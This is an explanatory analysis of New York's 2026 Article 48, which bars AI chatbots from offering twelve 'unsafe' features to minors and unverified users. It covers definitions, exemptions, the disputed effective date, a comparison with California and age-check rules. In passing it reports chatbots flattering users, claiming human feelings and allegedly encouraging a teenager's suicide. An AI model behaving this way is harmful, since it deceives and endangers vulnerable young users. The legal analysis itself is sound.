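# How New York will enforce its AI companion law for minors from January 2027

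## What is the law, and when does it take effect?

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law forbids any person or business that provides an AI chatbot (an "operator") from offering any of twelve "unsafe" features to users who are under 18 or whose age the operator has not checked. The features range from claims of human emotion to encouragement of self-harm. The state attorney general enforces the ban and can ask a court for damages, orders to stop the violations, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

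The ban applies to any "covered AI companion". The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines this as a generative AI system that people address in ordinary written or spoken language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The definition does not require a company to sell the product as a companion, so it could also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

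Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill S9051B on October 28, 2026. The bill sets an effective date of January 1, 2027, but that date is less certain than most coverage suggests.

By July 2026 a dozen states had some form of chatbot safety law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that states are moving beyond disclosures and crisis protocols to rules on how chatbots work (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York made that change in under eighteen months.

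### Article 47, the law already in force

According to the public broadcaster WSKG (2025), Hochul worked with lawmakers to include New York's earlier AI companion law, Article 47, in the state budget they passed in May 2025. The law took effect on November 5, 2025 and protects users of all ages. It applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship, according to *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, Mitrani's explainer for the law firm Fenwick. Such a system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.

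Operators of these systems have two main duties. They must tell users they are talking to an AI and repeat the reminder every three hours in a continuing conversation. They must also keep a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. Mitrani notes that the statute does not explicitly give users a right to sue.

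Under the older law, Article 47, a chatbot can tell a 14-year-old that it loves them as long as it shows the required reminders on schedule and responds to talk of suicide with a crisis line. Article 48 targets such declarations of love. Under section 1804(3), it does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" Article 47, so a company whose product simulates a relationship will have to comply with both.

| | Article 47 | Article 48 |
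|---|---|---|
| Starting date | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027, according to the bill text |
| Users it protects | All ages | Minors, and users of unchecked age |
| Products | AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship | Any covered AI companion, including general chatbots that fit the definition |
| Main duties | Disclose that the user is talking to an AI; respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Withhold twelve unsafe features |
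| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 a day | $25,000 per violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### The evidence put to lawmakers

A July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group focused on children and technology, appears at nearly every stage of the bill's history. The governor's office was still citing it at the signing (Gioino, 2026, *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action*, Fortune). The full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), covers 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Of these, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily.

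NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, collected the answers between April 30 and May 14, 2025. According to the method note in EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), 719 of the teenagers came from a probability panel, whose members are recruited at random. The other 341 came from a nonprobability panel, and NORC weighted the combined sample. The claim to represent the whole country therefore depends on that weighting for about a third of the respondents.

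The definition of a companion matters more. Robb and Mann defined companions for respondents as "digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal, and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. ChatGPT and Claude counted if a teenager used them as companions, but homework helpers did not. That is a hard distinction for a 13-year-old to make. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research and the report's co-author, has wondered whether some respondents missed it and counted ordinary use of ChatGPT (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot*, Education Week). Robb still thought that a lot of children were using companions, even if the figure was somewhat inflated.

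Advocates have also rounded the 72% figure up. When Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill, Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, said that three in four teenagers "use AI companions". The 72% includes teenagers who had tried one only once.

Robb and Mann's survey asked teenagers how they use companions, but it did not measure their mental health or follow them over time, so the results cannot show whether companions leave anyone worse off. On the question that came closest to measuring harm, 34% of the teenagers who had used a companion said that something it said or did had made them uncomfortable, though for more than half of those it had happened only once or twice. A third of users had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. But 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 39% said they had practised social skills with a companion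 and then used them in real life.

Lawmakers cited individual cases as evidence of harm. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who carried the bill in the Assembly, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. In the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, the committee pointed to settlements by Character.AI and Google in lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, some of which involved deaths. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot.

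These cases are grave, but most of what is publicly known about them comes from families' accounts and court filings, and a settlement ends a lawsuit without a finding of fact. They are also not evidence of how common such harm is. Robb and Mann argue that if nearly three quarters of teenagers have used companions, even a small rate of harm means many injured children. That is a reasonable argument for caution, though it does not establish the rate.

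A different argument, from Common Sense Media, helps to explain why Article 48 covers more than companion apps. In *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for lawmakers, the group argued that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can do the same kinds of harm. A child may start with schoolwork, move on to personal topics and come to treat the answers as a trusted friend's advice. There is some evidence for this, at least for the personal use. In a June 2026 study by the research organization Rand, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had gone to chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to Yanes's Newsday report, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026).

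### From bill to law

Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced S9051 on January 27, 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media helped develop it. James's office will enforce Article 48. Common Sense Media is the group behind the survey, so Steyer was describing a law he helped shape when he later called it the strongest of its kind in the country. The first draft let affected users bring their own civil actions, but the final text omits that provision.

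According to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026), senators amended the bill into its final form, the B version, on June 1. The Senate passed it unanimously on June 4, and the Assembly voted the next day, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. Bloomberg Government reported that the Assembly vote was also unanimous.

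The exact vote counts are less certain. TechTimes' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* gives them as 137-0 in the Assembly and 60-0 in the Senate, citing a group called the Transparency Coalition, but no official roll call has turned up to confirm them. They are plausible, since the chambers have 150 and 63 seats and some members usually miss a vote.

The bill passed both chambers unanimously, but it had opponents outside the legislature. In a memo of May 9, the Business Council of New York State, a business group, objected that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and warned that it "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools. The memo predates the June 1 amendments, so some of its criticism may not apply to the final text, but the broad definition remained. More than 20 organizations and over 300 mental health practitioners supported the bill, according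 to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies. Its director, Sacha Haworth, urged Hochul to sign the bill "as passed".

New York's legislature can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor, whose office often uses the time to negotiate changes. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* explained that Hochul had until the end of 2026 to act, and could sign popular bills before the November election while leaving controversial ones until afterwards. She signed this bill six days before the vote, during a campaign that emphasized reining in large technology companies. Gioino dates the signing to Tuesday, October 27. The Associated Press and Newsday both give Wednesday, October 28, as does the Senate's bill page, which lists the law as Chapter 368, according to Bot Mutiny's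 commentary *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

### January 1 or June 1?

Under Section 3 of the bill, the act "shall take effect January 1, 2027." The section also allowed the attorney general to start making rules immediately so they could be ready by then. Levy, LaCasse and Yanes give January 1, as does the local news site Fingerlakes1.com in *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots* (2026).

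Bot Mutiny raises doubt about the effective date by mentioning an unnamed news report that put it at June 1, 2027. It also says the governor's announcement promised the restrictions only "in the coming months", which fits either date. The Senate's page for the bill lists an "approval memo.6", a statement that a New York governor may file when signing a bill. Some of these memos give only the governor's reasons, while others record an agreement with the legislature to change the new law.

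Such a change is called a chapter amendment. A New York governor cannot rewrite an ordinary bill before signing it. If the governor wants different terms, the governor and the legislature can agree on them privately, and the governor then signs the bill as passed. Lawmakers introduce a second bill with the agreed changes, usually early in the next session. That bill must pass both chambers and be signed by the governor like any other, and until then the original text is the law. A chapter amendment can move a starting date, narrow a definition or lower a penalty.

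Hochul used this route for the state's best-known AI law, the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. She signed it on December 19, 2025, reportedly on the understanding that chapter amendments would follow in January (JD Supra, *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*). For a time, companies knew they would have to obey a new law but could not read its final wording.

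It is unknown whether the same is happening with Article 48. Searches up to December 6, 2026 did not find the text of memorandum 6, the report of a June date, or an amending bill. The memorandum's number is weak evidence for an agreed amendment. The state numbers these documents in order through the year, so a sixth memorandum alongside a 368th chapter suggests that Hochul seldom writes one, and an agreed amendment would be an obvious reason to do so. A chapter amendment is therefore a real possibility, but a June date is a guess. The news reports that give January 1 do little to settle the matter, because their writers may all have taken the date from the bill, which would include it whether or not a side agreement existed.

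The law will probably first apply on January 1, 2027. Under New York's constitution, the legislative session opens on the first Wednesday after the first Monday in January, which in 2027 is January 6. Unless lawmakers return to Albany in December, they cannot pass an amending bill before Article 48 is in force. A later amendment could still postpone the duties, and its wording would determine how violations from the first days of January are treated. Nothing in the enacted text supports a June start, so an operator that plans for one based on an unconfirmed report is taking a risk.

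## Which chatbots and which replies break the law?

To prove a violation of Article 48, the attorney general will not have to show that the operator meant harm or that a child suffered any. Most cases will depend on whether the product meets the definition of a covered AI companion and whether what it did is on the list of twelve features.

### What counts as a covered AI companion

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the enacted text of Article 48, defines a covered AI companion as a generative AI system that people can address in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing" and "adaptive" responses. A generative system produces new text, sound or images modelled on existing data, so a phone menu that plays recorded sentences is not covered. The text does not define "ongoing" or "adaptive", but in their ordinary sense they describe a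 conversation in which each reply takes account of what came before. That might exclude a tool that summarizes one document and then stops.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude appear to fit every part of this definition. It "includes but is not limited to" the companions that Article 47 regulates, and the words "not limited to" would have no purpose if Article 48 covered only those companions. The chatbots' makers could still object that the law's title and key term both refer to companions, and that a homework helper is not one, but this wording makes their argument weak.

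The drafting history also supports a broad reading of the law. The first draft, which Common Sense Media helped to develop, regulated "advanced chatbots". Lawmakers later changed that term but kept the wording of its definition. News reports of a law on "companion chatbots", such as Levy's, can therefore give readers too narrow an idea of what it covers.

New York's definition is broad compared with other states'. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the earlier laws apply only to chatbots with human-like traits. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, said that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

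The duty falls on whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A company that licenses a model and offers it through its own chat window is therefore an operator. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) warns such companies against treating compliance as the vendor's responsibility alone.

The law protects only users who are in New York when they use the chatbot, because section 1805 treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere. Neither the user's home state nor the operator's location matters. A 15-year-old from Ohio, for example, is protected on a school trip to Manhattan. The law does not specify how an operator should establish where a user is, or what follows if a user disguises their location.

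### The three exemptions

Article 48 exempts chatbots that an operator makes available solely for one of these purposes:

- customer service, including information about a business's products, services and accounts
- efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance
- a business's internal purposes or its employees' productivity

Customer service bots and efficiency, research or technical tools must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This condition does not apply to internal business tools.

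The exemption's requirement that a bot be "unable" to discuss other topics is strict. Many businesses build customer service bots on a general model and instruct it to stick to shoes or flights, but a persistent user can sometimes get such a bot to discuss something else. If a court reads the requirement literally, a bot that merely declines most off-topic questions does not qualify. A retailer's bot that loses the exemption would violate the law only if it also had one of the twelve unsafe features.

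General assistants fail both tests because people use them for research and nearly everything else. A coding assistant has a good claim to count as technical assistance if it can discuss only code, but not if it will also chat about a breakup.

The law has no exemption for education. The newsletter article *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an open-ended tutor is not exempt just because a student uses it for homework. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might count as research or technical assistance, although teaching is not clearly either.

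Amendments to the first draft of the bill added an exemption for efficiency, research and technical tools. They also narrowed the exemptions by adding a condition about off-topic questions for customer service bots and by dropping the mention of internal tools at state and local government agencies.

### Does the law shut minors out?

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), the May memo that predicted an effective ban on minors, lists many products that the definition would cover, including homework and tutoring tools in schools and libraries; apps for reading, language learning and accessibility; shopping assistants; and research assistants in higher education. The Business Council argued that none of these poses the dangers of a companion chatbot. It expected students from poorer households to lose the most, because some of them use AI tools in place of private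 tutors.

Other industry groups made similar objections. Kyle Sepe of the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote in June that vague and subjective definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) proposed protecting only children under 13. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, has warned that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools and homework help, according to Brinsa.

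Supporters answer that the law removes features and leaves the chatbots in place. Common Sense Media told lawmakers in a fact sheet that the bill stops operators from providing unsafe features to minors. On that reading, a 14-year-old can still use ChatGPT for chemistry if their version has none of the twelve features. Assemblymember Bores answered opponents by saying that lawmakers could no longer "look New York parents in the eyes" and tell them that the legislature was not taking their children's safety seriously, Bloomberg Government reported. His remark gives a reason to act but does not address whether the definition is too broad.

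The sponsor's own announcement of the bill is closer to the opponents' description. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the aim was to stop chatbots from "offering their services to minors" when the technology contains certain unsafe features. A company that cannot remove such a feature has to keep minors away from the product.

The law bans no chatbot outright, so the Business Council is wrong about the text, but it may be right about the effect. A company can switch off memory or delete a romantic persona. Flattery and opinion are harder to remove because they are matters of phrasing that can appear in a general model's replies on any topic. An operator that doubts it can suppress them may block everyone under 18 instead. How likely that is depends on how strictly the attorney general and the courts read the list.

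### The twelve unsafe features

Section 1800(8) gives the features letters from (a) to (l). The table groups them by subject, so (f) comes out of order.

| Group | Feature | Change from the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relationship | (a) Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | The draft covered characters of any kind |
| Simulated relationship | (b) Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority | Authority roles added; examples such as friend and coach removed |
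| Simulated relationship | (c) Presenting replies as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals | Now applies even if the user asks |
| Simulated relationship | (d) Flattery or sycophancy | No longer has to come at the expense of safety |
| Simulated relationship | (e) Raising the user's emotions unasked, beyond a direct response | None |
| Simulated relationship | (g) Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | New |
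| Simulated relationship | (h) Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by rule | Deception added |
| Use of personal information | (f) Using health or personal information that the user gave over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | None |
| Dangerous content | (i) Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Physical harm to others removed |
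| Dangerous content | (j) Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, isolation, or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults | None |
| Dangerous content | (k) Pursuing engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails | None |
| Dangerous content | (l) Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Separate ban on luring users into sexual exchanges removed |

Few people would defend the dangerous content, but even there the wording is imprecise. All drinking by a 15-year-old might count as "unlawful" alcohol use, so a cocktail recipe could facilitate it. Feature (k) is odder because it refers to the chatbot's own guardrails, so an operator with few guardrails has few to override. The Business Council called this provision vague and circular, and the wording did not change afterwards.

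The items on simulated relationships come close to describing what companion apps are for, so an app that complied fully would have little companionship to offer a teenager. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, has noted that Article 47 used unsolicited emotional questions to identify an AI companion, while Article 48 lists the same behaviour as unsafe for minors.

As The Business Council complained, a chatbot that says in every conversation that it is an AI can still break the law. Feature (g) covers anything with a tendency to deceive minors, and the definition expressly includes "credulous and unthinking minors". Most of the other features do not depend on deception.

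### What lawmakers changed

The first draft banned chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. The Business Council replied that a shopping assistant would break the law by telling a customer "I found three options for you." The final text drops the ban, so a chatbot may speak in the first person as long as it does not claim a human life or human feelings.

Lawmakers broadened the provision on flattery, and this amendment expands the law's reach into ordinary conversation more than any other. The first draft covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy" over the user's safety. That would have included praise for a child's plan to stop eating, but not praise for a child's poem. The enacted text covers any output that engages in flattery or sycophancy, and it defines neither word.

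The first draft listed flattery, opinions and emotional questions as examples under one heading, features that simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship. An operator could have argued that a dry compliment simulates no relationship and so falls outside the ban. The enacted text removes the heading and prohibits each item separately. However, (h) still refers to "any other design feature that simulates companionship" or deceives minors, and an operator could argue that the word "other" implies the items before it are also about companionship or deception. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to read a limit into the flattery provision that its words do not contain.

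Lawmakers also removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the list of dangerous content. A chatbot therefore does not have an unsafe feature merely because it encourages a teenager to stab a classmate, though it does if it encourages him to cut himself. Other laws may well apply to the reply about stabbing. The enacted text includes no reason for the removal, which is hard to reconcile with the law's aim of protecting children from chatbots.

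### Five replies tested against the wording

Flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise, and sycophancy means pleasing people by agreeing with them. Accurate praise for a correct answer is neither, so a chatbot can probably tell a 13-year-old "Correct, and your second step is very clear" without breaking the law. Telling the child "You're a genius" after an easy sum is probably unlawful. Much of what a friendly tutor says falls between these examples, such as "That's a smart question", an example from Popular AI.

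The Business Council's example is "I think you did a great job on that answer." Lawmakers have since allowed the pronoun "I", but "I think" may still present the praise as the chatbot's personal opinion under (c). A cautious operator would have its chatbot leave out "I think" and comment on the work instead of the child. A tutor that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" has a further problem under (b), which forbids it to state or imply a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure.

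Because (c) covers "prompted or unprompted" outputs, a chatbot may not give an opinion "framed as" its own even when a teenager asks, "What do you think?" If asked which of two opening paragraphs is better, it can answer that the second is stronger because it states the argument sooner. That reply gives a reason without presenting the chatbot as having personal tastes. Replying "I like the second one, it really moved me" gives the same advice but very likely breaks the law. The provision therefore restricts phrasing more than content. An operator can comply without making its chatbot useless for schoolwork, but doing so every time across millions of conversations will be difficult.

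The law poses a more serious problem for role-play. If a history student asks a chatbot to be Abraham Lincoln and answer questions about the Civil War, it might reply, "I was born in a log cabin in Kentucky." That reply seems to violate feature (a), which forbids outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" who is human.

The operator's best defence is that the student set up the game, so the student could not believe what the reply suggests. But item (a) does not mention deception, which item (g) covers separately. The word "fictional" also counts against the defence, since hardly anyone who talks to a chatbot playing Sherlock Holmes thinks they are talking to Holmes. Writing the replies in the third person ("Lincoln would have answered that...") avoids the problem but makes the lesson duller. Without an exemption for education, classroom products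 built around historical characters are among those most clearly at risk.

The two remaining replies come from the Future of Privacy Forum, as Brinsa reports them. In one, a chatbot tells a child who has confided in it, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The Forum says this could be either encouragement or prohibited flattery. Flattery may be the lesser problem, because pride is a human emotion and the reply suggests that the chatbot feels it, which matters under (a). Parents and teachers also tell children they are proud of them, so the reply could imply a personal relationship or an authority role under (b).

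So the sentence probably breaks the law, even though many adults would want a child to hear something like it. The chatbot could instead say, "Telling someone was a good step. Is there an adult you trust who could help?" This encourages the child without claiming any feeling, and directs the child to a trusted adult instead of the chatbot. It may also be the better answer for a child who has just disclosed abuse.

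In the Forum's other example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The wording is much clearer here than on flattery. An allergy is information about the user's health, the child supplied it in an earlier session, and (f) forbids the operator's product to "use" it. The provision has no exception for safety or parental consent.

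The operator can still guard against an allergic reaction. The chatbot can tell everyone that the bar contains peanuts, which uses no information about this child, and it may also ask about allergies each time. Since (f) covers only information "acquired from the user", an allergy that a parent enters in an account profile seems to fall outside it. But the operator loses the personal warning that a child may have come to expect.

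At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, according to LaCasse. The law's text on unsafe features is narrower, because it restricts using information, not storing it. But the ban on using information from "any previous user session" applies however recent the session was, and the text does not define a session. If closing an app ends one, a chatbot might not be allowed to use something a child told it five minutes earlier.

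The same provision creates a more serious problem than the one in the candy example. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how high a certain bridge is. Tuesday's question is alarming because of what she said on Monday. But (f) covers more than what the chatbot displays, so read literally, it also forbids a background safety system from connecting the two. Operators can still meet Article 47's duty to detect signs of suicidal thinking by checking each session separately, but a law meant to prevent suicides would then be weakening their safety systems. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over this use, and a rule or an amendment could make clear that it is allowed.

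### One stray reply or a built-in feature?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and no known method guarantees that it will never produce a forbidden sentence. The most important question for enforcement is therefore whether one such sentence breaks the law, and the text can be read either way.

Section 1800(8) defines unsafe features as "design features that, at any point during" an interaction, do one of the listed things. The words "at any point" favour the attorney general because they don't require a pattern, and most of the listed items describe single outputs. On this reading, a screenshot of one flattering reply to one child proves a violation, and every large operator with users under 18 would probably be in breach on the first day. The Business Council objected that the bill gave operators no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties, and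 the enacted law still doesn't give them one.

Operators will rely on the words "design feature" to argue that one unplanned reply does not break the law. Section 1801 makes it unlawful to "provide" unsafe features, and "provide" would be an odd word for a slip. A feature is ordinarily part of a product, like a memory function or a persona that tells users it misses them. If one unplanned sentence were enough, lawmakers could have banned the outputs themselves and left out the word "design". "At any point" can also be read naturally as referring to when a chatbot misbehaves rather than to how many replies it takes. On that reading, the phrase prevents an operator from arguing that its chatbot behaves well for the first hour and starts acting like a girlfriend only in the third.

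But if a design feature has to be deliberate, as a strict version of the operators' reading requires, the ban on promoting suicide would cover almost nothing, because no company sets out to build a chatbot that promotes suicide. That would be so even though lawmakers passed the bill with cases like Adam Raine's in mind. Sycophancy raises the same problem, since it usually emerges from training without anyone choosing it.

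A workable middle position would treat a feature as a tendency of the product, intended or not. The attorney general would then have to show that the chatbot produces the forbidden kind of reply under conditions an investigator can repeat. If ten test accounts all received declarations of love, that would be strong evidence, unlike one odd sentence that nobody can reproduce. This reading gives effect to both phrases and seems to be the one a court is most likely to adopt, though no court has yet considered either phrase.

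The Future of Privacy Forum has identified the same uncertainty. Brinsa considers it the most significant part of the law and advises companies not to assume that a generally well-behaved chatbot is safe. Gluck told Levy that the broad categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", which could complicate enforcement. The attorney general could settle much of this by issuing rules. How a court would count violations when it sets penalties and whether wording this vague is constitutional are separate questions.

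### California's different approach

California regulates many of the same products by another method. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its 2026 chatbot law, Senate Bill 1119 (known as Adam's Law), on September 10, according to the law firm ZwillGen's explainer (Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*). LaCasse calls it Senate Bill 3001, but that is the number of Hawaii's chatbot law. Tobey and colleagues list that number under Hawaii, and the California Legislature's analysis uses SB 1119.

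The California law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The California law exempts certain video game bots and stand-alone voice assistants, and colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education. New York's law exempts none of these by name.

The larger difference is in what an operator has to do. From July 1, 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot in California must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed describes a duty to take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" risks to children. If a chatbot in California tells a child that it is proud of her, the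 operator can point to its testing and safeguards and argue that it took reasonable care. The text of New York's law contains no such defence, so an operator could be liable for a prohibited feature even after months of testing.

California's rule on memory is also less strict. Operators there must turn off persistent memory for children by default, which normally means someone can turn it back on. In New York, a parent cannot authorize a chatbot to use what a child said yesterday, even to remember a peanut allergy.

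California's method depends on auditors noticing when a company has produced a thorough risk assessment but an unsafe chatbot. New York's method directly tests how the chatbot behaves, but it gives a careful company little assurance that it has done enough. Brinsa notes that a company operating in both states will have to satisfy both tests with one compliance program.

Documents California requires could also matter in a New York case. If a company's risk assessment records that its chatbot tends to flatter teenagers, the company will find it hard to argue that a flattering reply was an isolated output and not a feature.

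## How must a company find out who is under 18?

Article 48 lets operators offer the twelve features only to adults whose age they have established by a permitted method. Most of the detail on those methods is in the attorney general's rules for social media feeds, and those rules take effect 24 days after Article 48 does.

### The two-part test

Section 1801(1) of the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), allows an operator to provide unsafe features to a covered user only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used a permitted method to determine that. A method is permitted if it complies with Article 45 (the SAFE for Kids Act of 2024), the attorney general's rules under that act, and any further rules the attorney general makes for chatbots.

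An operator can meet the first condition without knowing a user's age, because a covered minor is a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. A 12-year-old who has never mentioned her age is therefore not a covered minor. Under this condition alone, an operator could comply by never asking. The second condition prevents that by requiring the operator to use some method of finding out.

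| User | Does the operator know the user is a minor? | Has the user passed a permitted check? | Are unsafe features lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who has told the operator their age | Yes | No | No |
| Someone the operator has never checked | No | No | No, even if the user is 45 |
| A 30-year-old who passed a check | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 16-year-old who wrongly passed a check | No | Yes | Yes, until the operator learns the user's age |

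Once a company knows a user is a minor, the ban in Article 48 applies without exception, even if a parent consents. The SAFE for Kids Act, by contrast, allows algorithmic feeds for minors with parental consent.

The ban also covers adults whose age the company has not checked, so the attorney general does not have to prove that any child received a forbidden reply. An adult investigator in New York could open an account, skip the age check and record what the chatbot does.

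The bill's universal age check and its definition based on actual knowledge serve different purposes. The check protects children from operators that would rather not know their ages, while an operator that checked properly but got a wrong answer is protected by the definition. The Business Council complained in May that the two contradict each other. The law firm Fox Rothschild noticed the same tension and concluded that the bill "effectively shifts the burden" towards checking ages, whereas most companion laws protect minors only if the operator knows or has reason to believe they are under 18.

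That protection ends when the operator learns that the user is a minor, but Article 48 does not define actual knowledge. According to Kelley Drye's *AGs fight to keep kids safe* (2025), the draft SAFE rules counted a minor's own statement of age as actual knowledge if the operator could reasonably associate it with a user. This could matter more for chatbots than for feeds because people tell chatbots about themselves. Suppose a user who passed a face scan as an adult types, "I have a ninth-grade maths test tomorrow." The operator could argue that it does not know everything in its logs, but that would be harder to argue if its chatbot had responded by offering help with ninth-grade maths.

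### What adults may notice

An operator can avoid age checks altogether by withholding the unsafe features from everyone in New York, because Section 1801 does not require a check of someone who gets only the restricted version. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, urged the attorney general to take a similar approach to social media (EPIC, 2025). Platforms would turn restricted features off by default and check only users who ask to turn them on, so companies would collect less personal data.

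Adults who decline an age check could lose a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, its role-play as human characters and any answer it frames as an opinion. The Business Council was largely right that the bill would require adults to pass an age check, although only to use certain features and not the whole chatbot.

The threat of penalties also gives operators a reason to check as many adults as they can, which is the opposite of what EPIC wanted. Even a restricted chatbot will sometimes flatter a user, and if a court treats a single reply as a violation, flattering an unchecked adult would be one. Once an adult has passed a permitted check, the operator can no longer break Article 48 when dealing with that person.

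### The standard from January 1 to 24

The SAFE rules take effect on January 25, 2027. Until then, section 1804(1) requires operators to rely on a "reasonable age assurance method" that meets these conditions:

- The method reasonably guards against circumvention and reasonably minimizes how much information the operator keeps.
- The operator accepts a user's own word only if the user claims to be a minor. A box marked "I am over 18" is not enough.
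- The operator offers more than one method, and at least one of them either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

The text gives operators a choice, although LaCasse reported that one method must not rely on government ID. Two ID checks would satisfy the text if an outside company ran one of them and told the operator only that the user was an adult.

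The interim standard sets no maximum error rate and requires no outside certification, so a dispute about an age check made in early January would depend on whether the check was "reasonable". The SAFE rules will not be binding yet, but they will have been public for five months, and a court could easily use them as a guide.

It is less clear whether the interim standard ends on January 25. It applies "to the extent" that rules under section 1803 or age assurance rules under Article 45 are not in effect. Section 1803 lets the attorney general write rules for chatbots, but none had been found by December 6, 2026. An advocate for strict enforcement could therefore argue that the interim standard continues alongside the SAFE rules. The better reading is that the SAFE rules replace it, because section 1801(1) refers to "any additional regulations" for chatbots, which suggests there may never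 be any.

Under the SAFE rules, operators generally do not have to offer a choice of methods (Winecoff, 2026, *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*). An operator that offers only a certified face scan would therefore break the interim standard on January 24 but, on the better reading of the rules, comply the next day. It is safer to keep offering a second method.

Article 48 also has no provision for people who pass a check in early January by a method that the SAFE rules do not permit. A cautious operator would check them again after January 25, or use a certified method from the start. Postponing Article 48 to June would solve most of these problems, because the SAFE rules would already be in force.

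### What the SAFE rules require

The rules permit three kinds of method, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Age estimation is based on a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example from a selfie or a voice recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as activity on the platform or an email address. Age verification uses government identification or an official record.

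Email checks are the least familiar of these methods. Andy Lulham of the age-check company Verifymy told Gothamist that his firm looks at where someone has used an email address before, and can compare the address with the records of mortgage lenders, credit card companies and utilities (Vielkind 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). An address linked to a mortgage probably belongs to an adult. The check does not involve reading anyone's email.

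Whatever the method, the rules cap the share of minors it may wrongly classify as adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits:

| Age of the minor | Maximum share classified as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 to 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

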